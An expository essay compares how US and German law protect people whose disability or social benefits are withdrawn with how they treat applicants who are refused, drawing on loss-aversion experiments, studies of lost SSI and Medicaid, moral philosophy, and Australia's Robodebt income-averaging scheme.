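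Members of Congress worried that recipients would become impossible to remove. The Act therefore requires examiners to weigh the evidence neutrally, without first assuming that the person is or isn't disabled. But under the Social Security Administration's regulation, benefits continue if there has been no work-related improvement and no exception applies. The agency bears the burden of proof, at least on the question of improvement.

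SSA can end benefits without medical improvement in several situations. In the following three, it must still show that the person can work:

- Advances in treatment or technology, or vocational therapy, have made her able to work although her condition is the same. A better artificial limb might do this.
- New or better diagnostic methods show that her condition is less disabling than the earlier examiner believed.
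- Evidence from the time of an earlier decision, or newly found evidence about it, shows that the decision was wrong.

SSA can end benefits without showing that the person has improved or can work if she obtained them by fraud, cannot be found, or refuses without good cause to cooperate with the review or follow treatment that should restore her ability to work. It can also end benefits for someone who is already doing substantial work.

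This protection does not apply to the review at 18 of children who receive Supplemental Security Income, the benefit for disabled people with little money. The Social Security Administration's *Legal Standard for Determining if Disability Continues* (2022) tells staff to use the steps for new adult applicants, with one exception about work. A young person can therefore lose a benefit they have had since childhood even though their health has not changed.

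SSA still uses computers to decide whom to examine. LegiStorm's *Social Security* (1994) summarises a GAO report on how SSA combined computer profiling with recipients' answers to choose people for full medical reviews. The 1984 standard limits the harm a poor profile can do, because someone who is selected but has not improved goes through a review but should keep her benefit. How well this works depends on whether examiners agree about what counts as improvement, and GAO's *Social Security Disability Programs* (2006) concluded that they needed clearer guidance to apply the standard consistently.

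### Two people with the same medical file

Suppose Ruth and Carl are both 48-year-old former floor layers with the same damage to the lower spine and matching medical records from this year. Carl has received disability benefits since 2019, when an examiner decided a close case in his favour, and his back has not changed since. Ruth is applying for the first time. This year one examiner reads both files and concludes that a person with this spinal damage could do a seated job. She refuses Ruth's application but has to leave Carl's benefits in place, because his condition has not improved and no exception applies.

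An earlier award is usually some evidence that a person qualifies, but it adds little here because the examiner has all the current medical facts about Carl. The examiner thinks he can work, so if he should keep his benefit, the reason has to be something other than his health.

One reason to require improvement before ending Carl's benefit is that he has been out of work for seven years and has arranged his life around the payment. Another is that he faces repeated reviews. Suppose examiners split evenly on cases like his, and each one decides independently. Under the test SSA used in 1981, he would have a one in eight chance of getting through three reviews. Without that requirement, he would probably lose his benefit within a few years because an examiner saw a close case differently, even though nothing about him had changed.

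By the same arithmetic, the standard can favour people able to keep applying as well as existing recipients. If Ruth applied three times and half of examiners would approve her each time, she would have a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once, and the standard would then protect her too. These figures exaggerate both effects, because real decisions aren't coin tosses and the first refusal may influence a second examiner.

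Carl's protection seems fair, because a change of examiner is a poor reason to take away someone's income. But it doesn't justify denying Ruth benefits after a single reading of a file that half of all examiners would have approved. She needs a more careful first decision. The 1984 Act helped applicants like her a little by requiring SSA to assemble a medical history covering at least twelve months before finding anyone not disabled, and to test face-to-face meetings with applicants in at least five states.

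### How German law corrects mistakes in each direction

Book X of Germany's Social Code governs how public bodies decide on social benefits. Once the deadline for challenging a decision has passed, the decision normally stands even if it was unlawful. A teaching text on administrative law from Mohr Siebeck (2026) explains this as a matter of legal certainty. Book X allows exceptions, but it makes them much easier when the mistake hurt the person than when it helped her (*Zehntes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch*, 2001, in the copy kept up to date by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit).

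Section 44 requires an office to withdraw a decision if it misapplied the law or relied on wrong facts and so failed to pay a benefit it owed, even after the deadline for challenging the decision has passed. The office must then pay up to four years of arrears, unless the decision rested on information that the person had deliberately falsified or left incomplete. This applies to wrongful refusals as well as wrongful withdrawals. If a German office had turned down the warehouse worker in 2023 because of an outdated job record, she could still ask for a correction in 2026. The 1984 Act has no similarly general provision for refused applicants, although it did let some people with mental impairments file new applications that counted from an earlier date.

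Section 45 covers decisions that wrongly favoured someone from the start. The office may not withdraw such a decision if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves more weight than the public interest in correcting it. Lawyers call this protected reliance, and it usually applies if the recipient has spent the money or made a financial commitment that she can't undo without unreasonable hardship. Someone who signed a lease because of the benefit could therefore have a legal argument, as well as a moral one, against losing it.

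She loses this protection if she obtained the decision by deceit, threats or bribery. She also loses it if she deliberately or through gross negligence gave false or incomplete information about something important. The same applies if she knew the decision was unlawful, or didn't know only because she was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a particularly serious lack of care, so an ordinary slip on a form would not usually be enough.

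The social court in Hildesheim held in a 1997 accident insurance case that an office can withdraw a favourable decision only if the decision has been proved unlawful (HVBG, *Zur Rücknahme eines Verwaltungsaktes nach § 45 Abs. 1 SGB X*, 1997). The burden of proof is therefore on the office, and doubts are not enough.

Section 48 covers decisions that were correct when the office made them. If the facts or the law later change in a way that matters, the office must adjust a continuing benefit for the future. The adjustment should usually apply from the date of the change if the change helps the person, if she failed to report it through intent or gross negligence, or if she has since received income that reduces her claim. Under the income condition, she can owe money back even if she did nothing wrong.

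In this example, a woman receives notice of a pension in January 2023. The table compares a mistake in her award with a later change in her income.

| What happens | Future payments | Payments already made |
|---|---|---|
| The office overpays her by its own mistake and finds out in June 2024. She acted in good faith. | The office may reduce them unless her reliance outweighs the public interest | She keeps them |
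| The same, but the office finds out in June 2025 | The office must normally keep paying the higher amount | She keeps them |
| She deliberately gave false information, and the office finds out in 2030 | The office may reduce them | The office may reclaim them if it acts within a year of learning the facts |
| The award was correct, but she later receives income that reduces her claim | The office must reduce them | The office should usually reclaim the excess from the date of the change |

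The difference between June 2024 and June 2025 comes from a two-year limit on withdrawing continuing benefits. The limit rises to ten years if the recipient gave false information or knew, or should plainly have known, that the award was wrong. Even after ten years, the office can withdraw such an award if it is still paying a regular cash benefit when it opens the case. The American exception for past errors has no such deadline and does not require SSA to consider whether the recipient relied on the mistake.

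### Do these rules lock in mistakes?

The woman in the second row will keep receiving more than she should have been awarded, while a neighbour with the same work history gets the correct, lower amount. This outcome is harder to defend than the one in Carl's case, because everyone agrees that her first decision was wrong. Protection against withdrawal also costs money. In January 1984 SSA's acting head told a Senate committee that the disability provisions in a House bill, including its version of the improvement standard, would cost about $6 billion over five years.

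German law limits the problem. People who lied, or who ignored an obvious mistake, can lose the benefit long after two years have passed and may have to repay it. Book X also stops the overpayment from growing. Suppose the woman should get €1,000 a month but gets €1,100, and the correct amount rises by 3% a year. She keeps getting €1,100 until the fourth increase, when the correct amount passes €1,100 and she starts receiving that instead.

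That leaves honest recipients whose overpayments the office discovers too late. It seems right that the office bears the loss in these cases, because it made the calculation and had two years to check it, while the woman had no reason to suspect a mistake. The short limit also gives the office a reason to audit new awards early, though the office may respond, as Justice Black feared, by making applicants wait longer for a first decision.

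In the United States, the exception for past errors lets SSA stop paying benefits that it can prove were awarded by mistake. The improvement standard mainly preserves awards in close cases like Carl's.

### Fully automated decisions in German social law

Since 2017, section 31a of Book X has allowed an office to issue a decision entirely by computer if nothing about the case requires an official. The office must take into account any important facts the person has supplied that the automatic process would miss. Section 31a does not distinguish favourable decisions from unfavourable ones, so it covers withdrawals as well as grants. The EU AI Act also treats grants and withdrawals alike.

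Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a German public broadcaster may fully automate its notices about the household broadcasting fee only where it has no discretion or margin of judgement. Section 31a contains no such express limit.

Sections 45 and 48 still apply when a computer issues the decision, and they make some withdrawals much harder to automate than others. Before withdrawing an award that was wrong from the start, the office may have to weigh the person's reliance on it against the public interest, which is a good reason to involve an official. Reducing a benefit because recorded income has gone up is easier to automate, since it can require little more than subtraction.

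That makes errors in income records especially important. Section 24 normally gives people a chance to comment before an office interferes with their rights, but the office may skip this step when it adjusts an income-related benefit to changed circumstances or issues many similar decisions at once. If the system wrongly records a new job, a recipient may have no chance to correct it before her payment falls. An automated decision must take into account what she has told the office, but the office may not have asked her anything. She can recover the missing money under section 44 once she has shown that the record was wrong.

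## Whether losing hurts more than not gaining: experiments and studies of lost benefits

The American and German rules both protect people who have arranged their lives around a benefit. A simpler argument for protecting them is that losing something hurts more than never having had it, as Judge Friendly suggested in his remark about losing and not getting. Psychologists and economists have tested that idea for decades, mostly with small gambles and coffee mugs. Other economists have followed people who lost disability payments or health cover.

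### The value function and lambda

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described loss aversion in *Prospect Theory* (1979), a paper about how people choose between gambles. They argued that people judge a gamble by its possible gains and losses from a baseline, often what they have now. Economists had usually assumed that people judge it by how rich or poor it might leave them. Kahneman and Tversky's value function, a curve showing how much gains and losses matter to people, is steeper for losses than for gains, so a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The curve also flattens further from the baseline, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100.

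Researchers summarise the difference in steepness with a number, lambda. If lambda is 1, losing $100 feels exactly as bad as gaining $100 feels good. If it is 2, the loss feels twice as bad, and someone offered a coin toss that could cost her $100 would want a possible win of about $200 before accepting. A lambda below 1 means gains matter more than losses, which some economists call loss tolerance.

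In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curve numerically, giving a gain of x dollars a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A $100 gain is worth about 58 units and a $100 loss about −129. People still quote 2.25 as the typical lambda, but *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is the median from 25 graduate students who answered questions about lotteries with no money at stake.

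Suppose the warehouse worker has $1,200 a month without food assistance and $1,500 with it. She ends up with $1,200 whether the office refuses her application or stops her payment. If we consider only what she can buy, the harm is the same in both cases. This holds even if a dollar matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, because she is equally poor either way. Loss aversion distinguishes the cases because it treats the withdrawal as a $300 loss from $1,500 and the refusal as a missed $300 gain from $1,200. If lambda is 2, the withdrawal feels twice as bad as the refusal.

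### Sellers, buyers and choosers

The best-known experiments on this used coffee mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. The owners named the prices at which they would sell, and the other students named the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters had handed out the mugs by seating position, so the two groups should have liked them equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds of trading, the students traded four, one, two and two mugs. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

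The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for cash, and those markets worked almost exactly as economic theory predicts. Confusing rules or the effort of trading are therefore unlikely to explain the mug result.

To test whether buyers were just reluctant to spend money, the researchers divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers had a mug and could exchange it for cash. Buyers could pay for one. Choosers had no mug, and at each price they picked either a mug or that amount of cash. Sellers and choosers could therefore end up with the same things, either a mug or the cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. The choosers' median was close to the buyers', so the gap between sellers and buyers came mainly from the sellers' reluctance to give up what they had.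 The researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students, leaving the price tags on the mugs, and the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00, in the same order.

Sellers and choosers are a fairly good model of recipients and applicants. Both end up with either a mug or money, but only sellers have to give something up. However, a mug is something people use, while most benefits are money. Kahneman and colleagues found no such gap for the cash tokens, and they note that nobody feels a loss when swapping a $5 bill for $6. The ratio of roughly two to one for mugs therefore can't be assumed to apply to cash. Losing income can still hurt, since a family whose payment stops gets nothing in exchange. A home carer or health cover may be closer to the mug, because money doesn't easily replace either.

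In informal pilot tests, the researchers also found weaker effects when they gave students only the right to receive an object later, which is like the right a benefit recipient has to next month's payment.

### Is it loss aversion at all?

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the mug result came from how experimenters asked for prices. People who are used to bargaining may name a high selling price out of habit, even when the rules reward honesty. In 2005 Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions other experimenters had taken against such misunderstandings, including training and anonymity, and the gap between selling and buying prices disappeared. In *The Willingness to Pay* (2011), a reply to critics, they wrote that experimenters could turn the gap "on and off" by changing the procedure.

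Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) reassessed Plott and Zeiler's work, using data the pair had collected but not published, along with new data. They confirmed that the gap vanished for mugs but found that it persisted for lottery tickets under the same procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then tried to replicate the original finding and failed. Careful instructions can evidently shrink the gap, but nobody has shown that they reliably remove it.

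Another objection is that the gap is real but loss aversion may not cause it. David Gal, a marketing professor, ran his own mug experiments and noticed that the students hardly cared about the mugs. He told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*) that he began to wonder whether the students kept the mugs out of inertia. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argue that belief in a general loss aversion has persisted despite evidence against it, and that researchers should ask when losses matter more than gains and when they don't.

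This objection is especially important for benefits, because the mug experiments support protecting recipients only if they measure how much a loss hurts. A student who keeps a mug because trading seems like a nuisance may not be upset if someone takes it away. Her price would then mostly reflect how little she wanted to trade, not how much losing the mug would hurt.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports a replication led by Kai Ruggeri that defenders of prospect theory sometimes cite. The researchers put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated 94% of the individual results and 12 of the 13 comparisons that the theory depends on. This strongly supports Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, but it provides little evidence about the size of lambda. Ruggeri and Alí list six effects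 that the comparisons tested, such as people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, and loss aversion isn't one of them.

### How large lambda is, and for what stakes

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) give the broadest estimate in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. They collected 607 estimates of lambda from 150 articles and calculated a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The 1992 estimate of 2.25 is above that range.

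Even 1.955 may be a little high for a typical person. The working paper by Brown and colleagues gives a raw median of 1.69, which is below the mean because some very large estimates pull the mean up. Unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier review of shoppers' choices between brands gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and another that reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles on gambles gave 1.31. Brown's team left out studies that compared only buying and selling prices, so the mug experiments are separate evidence.

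People may not be loss averse when only a few dollars are at stake. Ert and Erev's *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (2013) lists high stakes among six features of an experiment that make people look more loss averse. In one test, 78% of people turned down an even chance of winning or losing about $30, but only 52% turned down the same bet for about $3. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) reported loss aversion even for small amounts, in samples that included experienced car buyers. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reran that study's tasks and got the same result. They then made the gains and losses equal in size and showed them in random order. Loss aversion for small amounts disappeared in five studies with 2,001 participants, according to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue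 of replications.

However, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon argue in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) that a refusal to bet is a poor measure of loss aversion, because it also reflects how people weigh probabilities. Using a method that separates the two, they tested 266 students in Rotterdam, some with sums around €10 and others with sums 200 times as large. Lambda was between 1.25 and 1.45 throughout, and only slightly lower for the small sums. The money was imaginary, because few students would volunteer to risk losing €2,000.

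The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. On average that bet loses money, yet 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists predicted the students' rate almost exactly but expected only 30% of the general public to accept. Across three surveys of a total of 3,000 people, about half of Americans were loss tolerant. Loss tolerance was particularly common among people with low incomes and little education, who are also more likely to need public benefits.

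The finding casts doubt on the habit of taking a lambda measured largely on students and applying it to welfare recipients. About half the studies behind the 1.955 average used university populations. But the finding doesn't show that poor people mind losing benefits less, because a willingness to bet $12 is weak evidence of how someone feels when the rent money doesn't arrive.

Average lambda seems to lie between about 1.3 and 2 for gambles worth tens of dollars or more, and may be close to 1 for gambles worth a few dollars. In the general American population, the typical person's lambda may be near 1 even for somewhat larger bets. Most of the evidence for stakes as high as a month's income comes from gambles with imaginary money. None of these experiments measured lambda for the loss of a benefit that someone lives on.

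### When a refusal feels like a loss

The baseline so far has been what a person already has, but some economists think it is what she expects to have. That would change who counts as losing something. On their view, an applicant who meets every published condition and has been told to expect a payment would experience a refusal as a loss, while a recipient who has known for a year that her benefit ends in June might feel little loss when it does.

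Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested this with 500 students who copied blurry Greek text for money. Each student chose in advance how many lines to copy. They had a 50% chance of being paid $0.20 a line, and otherwise received a fixed amount however many lines they copied. In one version, they had a 45% chance of receiving nothing and a 5% chance of receiving $20 as the fixed amount. In the other, these two chances were swapped.

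If people compare their pay only with what they have now, the fixed sums shouldn't affect how much they work. If they compare it with what they expect, a student who has $20 in mind will see earning $6 as a loss, and a loss-averse student will work more to avoid it. The researchers had measured each student's loss aversion beforehand, and more loss-averse students tended to increase their work more when the expected pay was higher. A second experiment with 1,024 people, about exchanging goods, also found stronger effects in more loss-averse people. In both experiments, about three quarters of participants were loss averse and one quarter gave more weight to gains.

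Expectations didn't explain everything, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that what people already have may matter too. But if expectations are even part of the baseline, loss aversion doesn't fully match the legal difference between recipients and applicants. It would be a reason to protect anyone whom the agency has led to expect a benefit, including some applicants. It would be a weaker reason to protect recipients whose benefit everybody knew was temporary.

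### Young people who lost disability payments at 18

Studies of real benefits measure what happens to people rather than estimating lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient. The most striking one looks at the review that children on Supplemental Security Income face when they turn 18. Congress introduced the review in a welfare law signed on 22 August 1996, so most young people who turned 18 shortly after that date were reviewed, while most who turned 18 shortly before it were not.

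Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith used this cutoff as a natural experiment in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (2022). People born a few weeks apart should otherwise fare about the same, so if those on one side of the cutoff do worse, the likely reason is that more of them lost the benefit. The economists linked Social Security files to criminal justice records and followed both groups for two decades.

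Losing the benefit increased the number of criminal charges by 20%. The rise was concentrated in offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, for which charges rose by 60%. The chance of being in prison in a given year also rose by 60%. Young people who lost the benefit were twice as likely to face a charge for one of these offences as to hold a steady job paying $15,000 a year. The public cost of policing and prison nearly cancelled out what the government saved on benefits.

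Deshpande had already used the same cutoff to study earnings in *Does Welfare Inhibit Success?* (2016). On average, young people who lost the benefit made up only a third of the lost cash through work. Those who stayed off it earned about $4,400 a year. Over 16 years, each was about $76,000 worse off than someone the agency had not removed.

The agency had found that these people did not meet the adult standard, so in that sense the withdrawals were correct. They still caused serious harm, some of it to crime victims and taxpayers. An agency that counts only the money it saves by stopping a payment will therefore overestimate the gain.

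The study can't separate the effect of losing the money from the effect of not having it, because everyone in it had the benefit as a child, and it compares those who lost it with those who kept it. A disabled 18-year-old who applied for the first time and was turned down might also have stolen to get by. The effect on crime lasted for more than twenty years, even though the difference in benefit receipt between the groups shrank, which suggests that timing matters. A criminal record from the age of 19 can keep someone out of work long afterwards, but this would be true whether the person had lost a benefit or been refused one.

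Applicants for disability benefits are often desperate too. In *Disability and Distress*, Deshpande, Tal Gross and Yalun Su (2021) found that bankruptcies, foreclosures and evictions peak around the time people apply. Approving an application made bankruptcy and foreclosure substantially less likely, so a refusal leaves many people without help when they badly need it.

### Losing Medicaid in Tennessee and gaining it in Oregon

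In 2005 Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from Medicaid to save money. In 2008 Oregon had room for some more low-income adults in its Medicaid programme, and about 90,000 people put their names down, so the state held a lottery.

*The Effect of Disenrollment from Medicaid on Employment, Insurance Coverage, and Health and Health Care Utilization* (Thomas DeLeire, 2019) compared adults in Tennessee with adults in other southern states. The share of people without insurance rose by almost five percentage points, so most of those who lost Medicaid did not find other cover. People visited doctors and dentists less, used free clinics more and reported worse health. *Losing Public Health Insurance* (Laura Argys and colleagues, 2020) found that residents' credit scores fell and their overdue debts grew in the parts of the state where more people lost cover.

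Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, so the comparison between winners and losers is unusually reliable. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) found that after a year, winners saw doctors more, had less medical debt and reported better health. In *The Oregon Experiment*, Katherine Baicker and colleagues (2013) found that after about two years, Medicaid had lowered the rate of depression by about nine percentage points and had almost ended catastrophic medical bills. It had not significantly changed blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar control.

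The Oregon results are usually read as the benefits of getting Medicaid, but they equally measure what the lottery's losers went without. People who wanted coverage and didn't get it had more debt and depression, and reported worse health, than people who did. They therefore suffered many of the same harms as people whose coverage Tennessee withdrew.

It is hard to tell whether the Tennessee harms were larger, because the people and the methods differed. Those who lost cover in Tennessee had often qualified under unusually generous rules and were less poor than the Oregon applicants. Researchers could use a lottery in Oregon, but could only compare Tennessee with other states.

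Comparing how losing and gaining Medicaid affect employment could be misleading. Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo (2014), in *Public Health Insurance, Labor Supply, and Employment Lock*, found that many people in Tennessee went to work after losing Medicaid, especially in jobs that came with insurance. But DeLeire, using different survey data, found no rise in employment there. In Oregon, gaining Medicaid had no significant effect on employment. Because economists disagree about whether employment rose in Tennessee, the contrast between the two states is weak evidence that people react more strongly to losing cover than to getting it.

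None of these studies compares how people fare after losing a benefit with how similar people fare after failing to get it. The disability reviews of 1981 to 1984 offered a good opportunity, because the agency judged recipients and applicants by the same standard. Some examiners are stricter than others, so researchers could have compared borderline recipients and borderline applicants who happened to get a strict one. If the recipients had then done worse than applicants in the same health, the difference would have been the extra harm of losing a benefit. Most of it would probably have come from financial commitments like leases and loans, and only part from how people felt.

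### Whether people get used to a loss

People's choices about gambles show how they expect a loss to feel, and that expectation may be wrong. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Deborah Kermer and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict how they would feel after winning or losing money in a game. Participants expected losses to affect them more than equal gains. Those who lost were less bothered than they had predicted, because they explained the loss away and didn't dwell on it. If people make the same mistake about losing benefits, stricter standards justified by loss aversion would protect them from a pain they overestimate.

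But people can explain away losing a few dollars in a laboratory more easily than losing part of their income. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Christopher Boyce and colleagues, 2013) used surveys that followed more than 28,000 people in Germany and 20,000 in Britain over several years. A fall in income lowered people's reported well-being by more than an equal rise improved it, and the difference was too large to explain by money mattering more to people who have less of it. This is probably the best evidence that losses of income affect people more than equal gains when they happen, and not only when people anticipate them. It isn't conclusive, because people often lose income when they fall ill, lose a job or separate from a partner, and those events also make people unhappy for other reasons.

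Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2010), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, found that about two thirds of the effect of higher income on happiness had worn off after four years. If the effect of a loss fades similarly, the loss-aversion coefficient lambda describes the first months after someone loses a benefit better than the years that follow.

Poverty seems to be an exception. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed Germans who fell into poverty and found little sign that they got used to it. They were less satisfied with their lives when they became poor and remained so for as long as the poverty lasted.

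That finding strengthens the case of both recipients and applicants. An official can't assume that a family will soon adjust to losing $300 a month if the loss makes it poor, or that an applicant who has been poor for two years has stopped minding. If the effects of poverty don't fade, a refusal that keeps someone poor does as much lasting damage as a withdrawal that makes someone poor. The withdrawal also adds the shock of the change, but that shock doesn't last as long.

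### From a feeling to a duty

Even if losses do hurt more, an agency might be wrong to act on this, because the same psychology affects the people who make its decisions. An official who stops a payment can picture the family she is hurting, but she can easily overlook an applicant who never receives one. Her reluctance to stop payments may then come from her own dislike of causing a loss, and the calculation should include the recipient's distress but not her discomfort. Researchers have also found this leaning towards inaction in language models.

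In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) offer a way to tell a good reason for keeping things as they are from a mere preference for the status quo. They wrote about whether it would be good to raise human intelligence, but the test is general. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something needs to explain why the present level is the best one. If she can't, she may have status quo bias.

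To apply the test to benefits, suppose an official has two files with the same doubtful evidence, one for a recipient and one for an applicant. She thinks it would be wrong to take $300 a month from the recipient and also wrong to give $300 a month to the applicant. She therefore wants to leave both people's situations unchanged, and the only obvious difference between them is that one already receives the money.

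The official may have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that change can itself do harm, as it would to a recipient who has signed a lease counting on the benefit. The earlier decision in the recipient's favour may also be evidence that isn't in the file. But these answers depend on the case, and they are weak for someone who has been on a benefit for three weeks and has made no plans around it. If the official's only answer is that people hate losing things, she can justify giving the recipient's interests some extra weight, mostly for the period before he adapts.

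Bostrom and Ord also describe a two-stage version of the test. Suppose food prices rise and Congress adds $20 a month so that families can buy what they bought before. Prices then fall back to their old level. If it now seems wrong to take the $20 away, even though families would be no worse off than at the start, perhaps they should have had the extra $20 all along. Someone who opposed the extra $20 before prices rose but opposes removing it now has to identify something that changed in between, such as commitments families made because of it.

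Eyal Zamir, an Israeli legal scholar, thinks the law's different treatment of losses and missed gains is easier to defend than this suggests. In *Law, Psychology, and Morality* (2014), he shows that the difference is widespread. The body of law for people who have been harmed by someone is much larger than the one for people who want a share of someone else's unfair gain. Constitutions commonly protect property from the state but less often guarantee that the state will provide it. He explains the difference partly by the fact that people who feel they have lost something are more likely to sue, which gives courts more chances to develop rules for them, and partly by judges sharing the ordinary intuition that losses are worse than missed gains.

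Besides explaining the pattern, Zamir connects it to a justification. If losses reduce people's welfare more than missed gains do, lawmakers who care about welfare should try harder to prevent losses. Most people also believe that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Since people judge harm from a baseline, they will see taking something away as harming and refusing to grant it as failing to help. A legal system that ignored this would conflict with the morality of the people who live under it.

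The welfare part of the argument is sound, but its strength depends on lambda. A lambda of 1.3 supports a much smaller difference in treatment than a lambda of 2. The argument is also partly circular, because the law helps shape what people expect. If it protects recipients strongly, they will come to see the benefit as theirs and feel its loss more. A legislature could create the opposite expectation by making every award short and clearly temporary. The size of the felt loss therefore can't be the only reason for choosing one rule over the other.

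The argument about harm is harder to apply to a monthly payment. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) argued that whether removing help counts as harming someone depends partly on who provided the help and whether it would continue without further effort. If I stop giving you help that I would have to keep providing, I may only be letting something bad happen to you. A welfare payment is help of that kind, because the state has to pay again every month. On this view, stopping future payments is more like refusing to grant them than like theft, though stopping or refusing them could still be unjust if the person is entitled to the money.

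Clawing back past payments differs from stopping future ones because the state has to take something the recipient already has or put her in debt. The psychology of loss and the moral rule against harming therefore both support limits on clawback more strongly than limits on stopping future payments. German law makes a similar distinction for honest recipients.

For future payments, loss aversion is a better argument for warning people than for requiring more proof before cutting a benefit. If part of the pain comes from getting less than they expected, an agency can reduce it by telling them early and lowering the payment in steps. Someone who learns in March that her $300 will become $200 in May and stop in July has time to adjust her plans and expectations. In July she will still be without the money, as will an applicant who never received it.

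## Robodebt and the automatic cancellation of Australian jobseeker payments

The case for caution in withdrawing benefits is strongest when a government takes back money people have already received. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government did this to hundreds of thousands of people through a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which combined data matching with simple arithmetic. A few years later, a different Australian system, based on fixed rules, kept cancelling current payments automatically after Parliament had let officials decide whether to cancel them.

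### From 20,000 files a year to an automatic letter

In Australia, people on benefits report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which reduces each fortnight's payment according to what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds a separate figure for their earnings over the whole year. Before Robodebt, officials examined about 20,000 mismatches between the two by hand each year and could ask an employer for pay records to find out when someone had earned the money.

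The new scheme left out most of that work. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment in the class action that followed, describes how the scheme worked. The software took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period, which is called income averaging, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, she had to explain why. If she did not explain it well enough, the department decided she owed a debt and could take the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account.

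Suppose Mia earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. Under an illustrative rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, A$500 of income reduces it by A$175. Over 13 fortnights, Mia appears to have been overpaid by A$2,275, although every payment was correct.

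Suppose Dan also earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights, but he claims benefit during those fortnights and reports none of his earnings. He claims no benefit for the rest of the year.

| | Actual income in each benefit fortnight | Averaged income | True overpayment | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A$0, reported correctly | A$500 | A$0 | A$2,275 |
| Dan | A$1,000, not reported | A$500 | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |

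The tax office's figure is accurate for both Mia and Dan, unlike the outdated job record in the warehouse worker's case. But a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money, which is the only difference between them. Averaging produces the same bill for both, which is too high for Mia and too low for Dan.

Averaging would work for people who earn the same amount all year, but very few recipients do. An expert who analysed government data for the official inquiry reported in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, income was stable through the year for under 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% on the main unemployment payment and 5% to 10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. For decades the government had also changed the benefit rules to encourage recipients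 to take casual and part-time work, the kind for which averaging fails.

Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a year much like Mia's. She worked full time for six months and then claimed a student payment while she studied. She spotted the mistake as soon as she saw how the department had calculated the debt.

### Four years of warnings

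In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required officials to consider a person's actual income in each fortnight, and policy staff warned that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong. The department advised that Parliament would have to change the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Ministers expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme.

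Some people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. The tribunal rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the 2023 report of a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

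Beach found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

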